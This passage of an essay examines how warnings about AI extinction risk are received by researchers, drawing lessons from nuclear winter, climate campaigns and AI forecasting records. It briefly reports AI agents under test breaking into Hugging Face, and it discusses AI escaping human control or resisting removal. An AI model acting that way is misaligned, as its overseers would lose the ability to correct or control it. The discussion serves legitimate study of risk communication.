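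Commercial motives make backlash more likely, and they can reduce the credibility of warnings even from people who have nothing to gain. An academic who repeats what Anthropic's staff say may look like part of the company's publicity. The effect should be smaller for someone who gave up a job to speak, as Hinton and Coxon did.

### Evidence within months

Scientists may have to wait until 2100 to learn whether a climate forecast was right, but AI forecasters can often check their predictions within a year. The *AI 2027* group published grades for its predictions about 2025 in February 2026. Of the older cases, only the Kuwait oil fires provided a comparable test, and Sagan's prediction about them was wrong.

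A forecaster whose predictions are tested often will almost certainly get some wrong. If a forecaster makes ten independent predictions a year, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten come true is only about 11% (0.8<sup>10</sup>). In nearly nine years out of ten, a critic will have at least one failure to quote. On average, eight of the ten predictions will be right, but readers will know that only if they see the full list.

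Evidence about AI risk can arrive quickly and still be open to dispute. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many people saw this as a warning about autonomous AI. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes how others replied that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards for the test, and how news coverage then turned to other topics. The essay describes the same pattern after floods and heatwaves.

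In the short run, evidence that arrives quickly makes backlash more likely against people who give exact dates. Over several years, it could make backlash less likely against forecasters who publish their scores, because researchers would have a record to judge them by. It will help much less with forecasts of extinction itself, because each year people survive is only weak evidence against a danger that might come from much more capable systems.

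### Comparisons with nuclear winter and climate change

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack wrote the essay that likened AI to nuclear winter rather than nuclear war. Salisbury CND's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, February 12, 2024* (2024) identifies them as security experts. In the text published by CISAC, the Stanford centre that summarised the essay, they worry that comparing AI to a nuclear attack will revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. They say AI has already begun to cause disruption, such as disinformation, political polarisation and fake media.

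The comparison works well for uncertainty, since the forecast of nuclear winter and the argument that humans could lose control of AI both rely on long chains of uncertain steps. The essay's version may also appeal to researchers who think talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

The nuclear winter comparison fits loss of control less well, because a superintelligent system, unlike soot, might resist attempts to remove it. That is the main reason people like Yampolskiy expect the first serious failure to be the last. The examples in the essay are also much milder than nuclear winter, which TTAPS and Ehrlich's group presented as a possible cause of extinction. Someone who uses the comparison may find that older scientists remember the dispute over nuclear winter better than the predicted effects of the smoke.

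Dahlgren compares the moment when AI begins to improve itself to a climate tipping point. Second Thoughts more cautiously argues that most of AI's harms will increase gradually with its capabilities, as climate damage does with temperature, so any limit governments choose will be somewhat arbitrary. The exception is the point at which AI could escape human control, and nobody knows where that is. Sagan lost part of his argument for disarmament by relying on a threshold that later research did not support.

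*Notes from the other existential risk* draws a related lesson from the 1.5°C target, which came to look like a cliff edge. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they hadn't lost. The author thinks people make the same mistake when they argue about when AGI will arrive, and suggests looking for preparations that would be useful whichever forecast is right. This is sensible advice, and the example of the twelve-year deadline supports it, but it would not satisfy someone who believes the only adequate preparation is to stop AI development.

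According to the same essay, climate campaigners long treated adaptation as surrender. In 1992 Al Gore called faith in it "a kind of laziness", though he had changed his mind by 2008. Researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI policy, now want societies to adapt to advanced AI as well as try to control which systems companies build. Work on adaptation might suit researchers who doubt the extinction argument but accept that AI will cause serious trouble.

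Second Thoughts, which treats the climate movement as a model, warns that "doomer" messages push people away, but its evidence is a journalist's impression of articles about climate anxiety. *Notes from the other existential risk* says that climate campaigners themselves relied too much on fear. It cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people named job loss as a concern and 27% named AI that escapes control. Those results might help a campaign choose its subjects, but the survey didn't test how any message affects people. The large experiments on fear provide little evidence that alarming messages generally backfire.

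*A case for courage* takes the opposite view, that people are ready to hear about extinction if someone tells them plainly. Its evidence is the author's own success in promoting a book. The author recalls no failed attempts but admits there were probably a few, and says a table meant to track them "quickly devolved into chaos". Without that table, readers can't tell how often bluntness worked.

Beard and Bronson (2023) drew lessons from the history of nuclear and other global risks for people who study such risks now. They recommend repeating key messages, modelling extreme scenarios and making the findings public. TTAPS did all of this and still met a fierce reaction. Given the RCP8.5 dispute, people who publish an extreme scenario should also say how likely they think it is, or readers will decide for themselves.

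### What someone addressing researchers could do differently

Three suggestions have been through some kind of test with machine learning researchers, though all the tests were small or had no comparison group.

- **Use technical texts that researchers have written for their colleagues (tested, weakly).** Conference authors preferred these in Gates and Burns's comparison, which measured only what readers liked.
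- **Talk through the argument in person and let the researcher object (tested, without a comparison group).** About half of those whom Gates interviewed later reported a lasting effect on their beliefs.
- **Worry less about a vivid style (tested, inconclusive).** In Field's small experiment a dramatic passage did not clearly put readers off more than calm ones did.

Everything else is inferred from the older disputes or from studies of the public. The most useful inference is probably that a warning should give its probability, time frame and conditions in the same sentence as the worst case. For example, a writer could say, "I think there is about a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 if companies keep building more capable systems without better ways to control them." The next sentence could say whether the 10% came from a model, a survey or the writer's own judgement, as Schneider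 advised climate scientists to do. Researchers who disagreed would then know exactly which claim they were disputing.

The suggestion to ask which step of the argument a researcher doubts is also only an inference from the finding that optimists and pessimists mostly disagree about causes and forecasts. Someone who thinks engineers will always be able to switch a system off needs different evidence than someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away. Repeating how large the catastrophe could be is unlikely to persuade either of them.

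Forecasters could show the old forecast beside the new one whenever they make a revision, using the same statistic for both, and list their failed predictions along with the successful ones. They could also show specialists the evidence before telling journalists the conclusion. Both suggestions are inferences, the first from the confusion over *AI 2027* and the second from TTAPS and Hansen's draft on melting ice.

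Policy demands could go in a separate document. This too is an inference about researchers, because the nearest test, Kotcher's experiment with a fictional climate scientist, used members of the public. Its results also varied by policy. An employee of an AI company could disclose any financial interest in the company and ask someone without one to check the argument before publication. No one has tested whether that would reduce suspicion, but it would at least give a sceptical researcher a second person to question.
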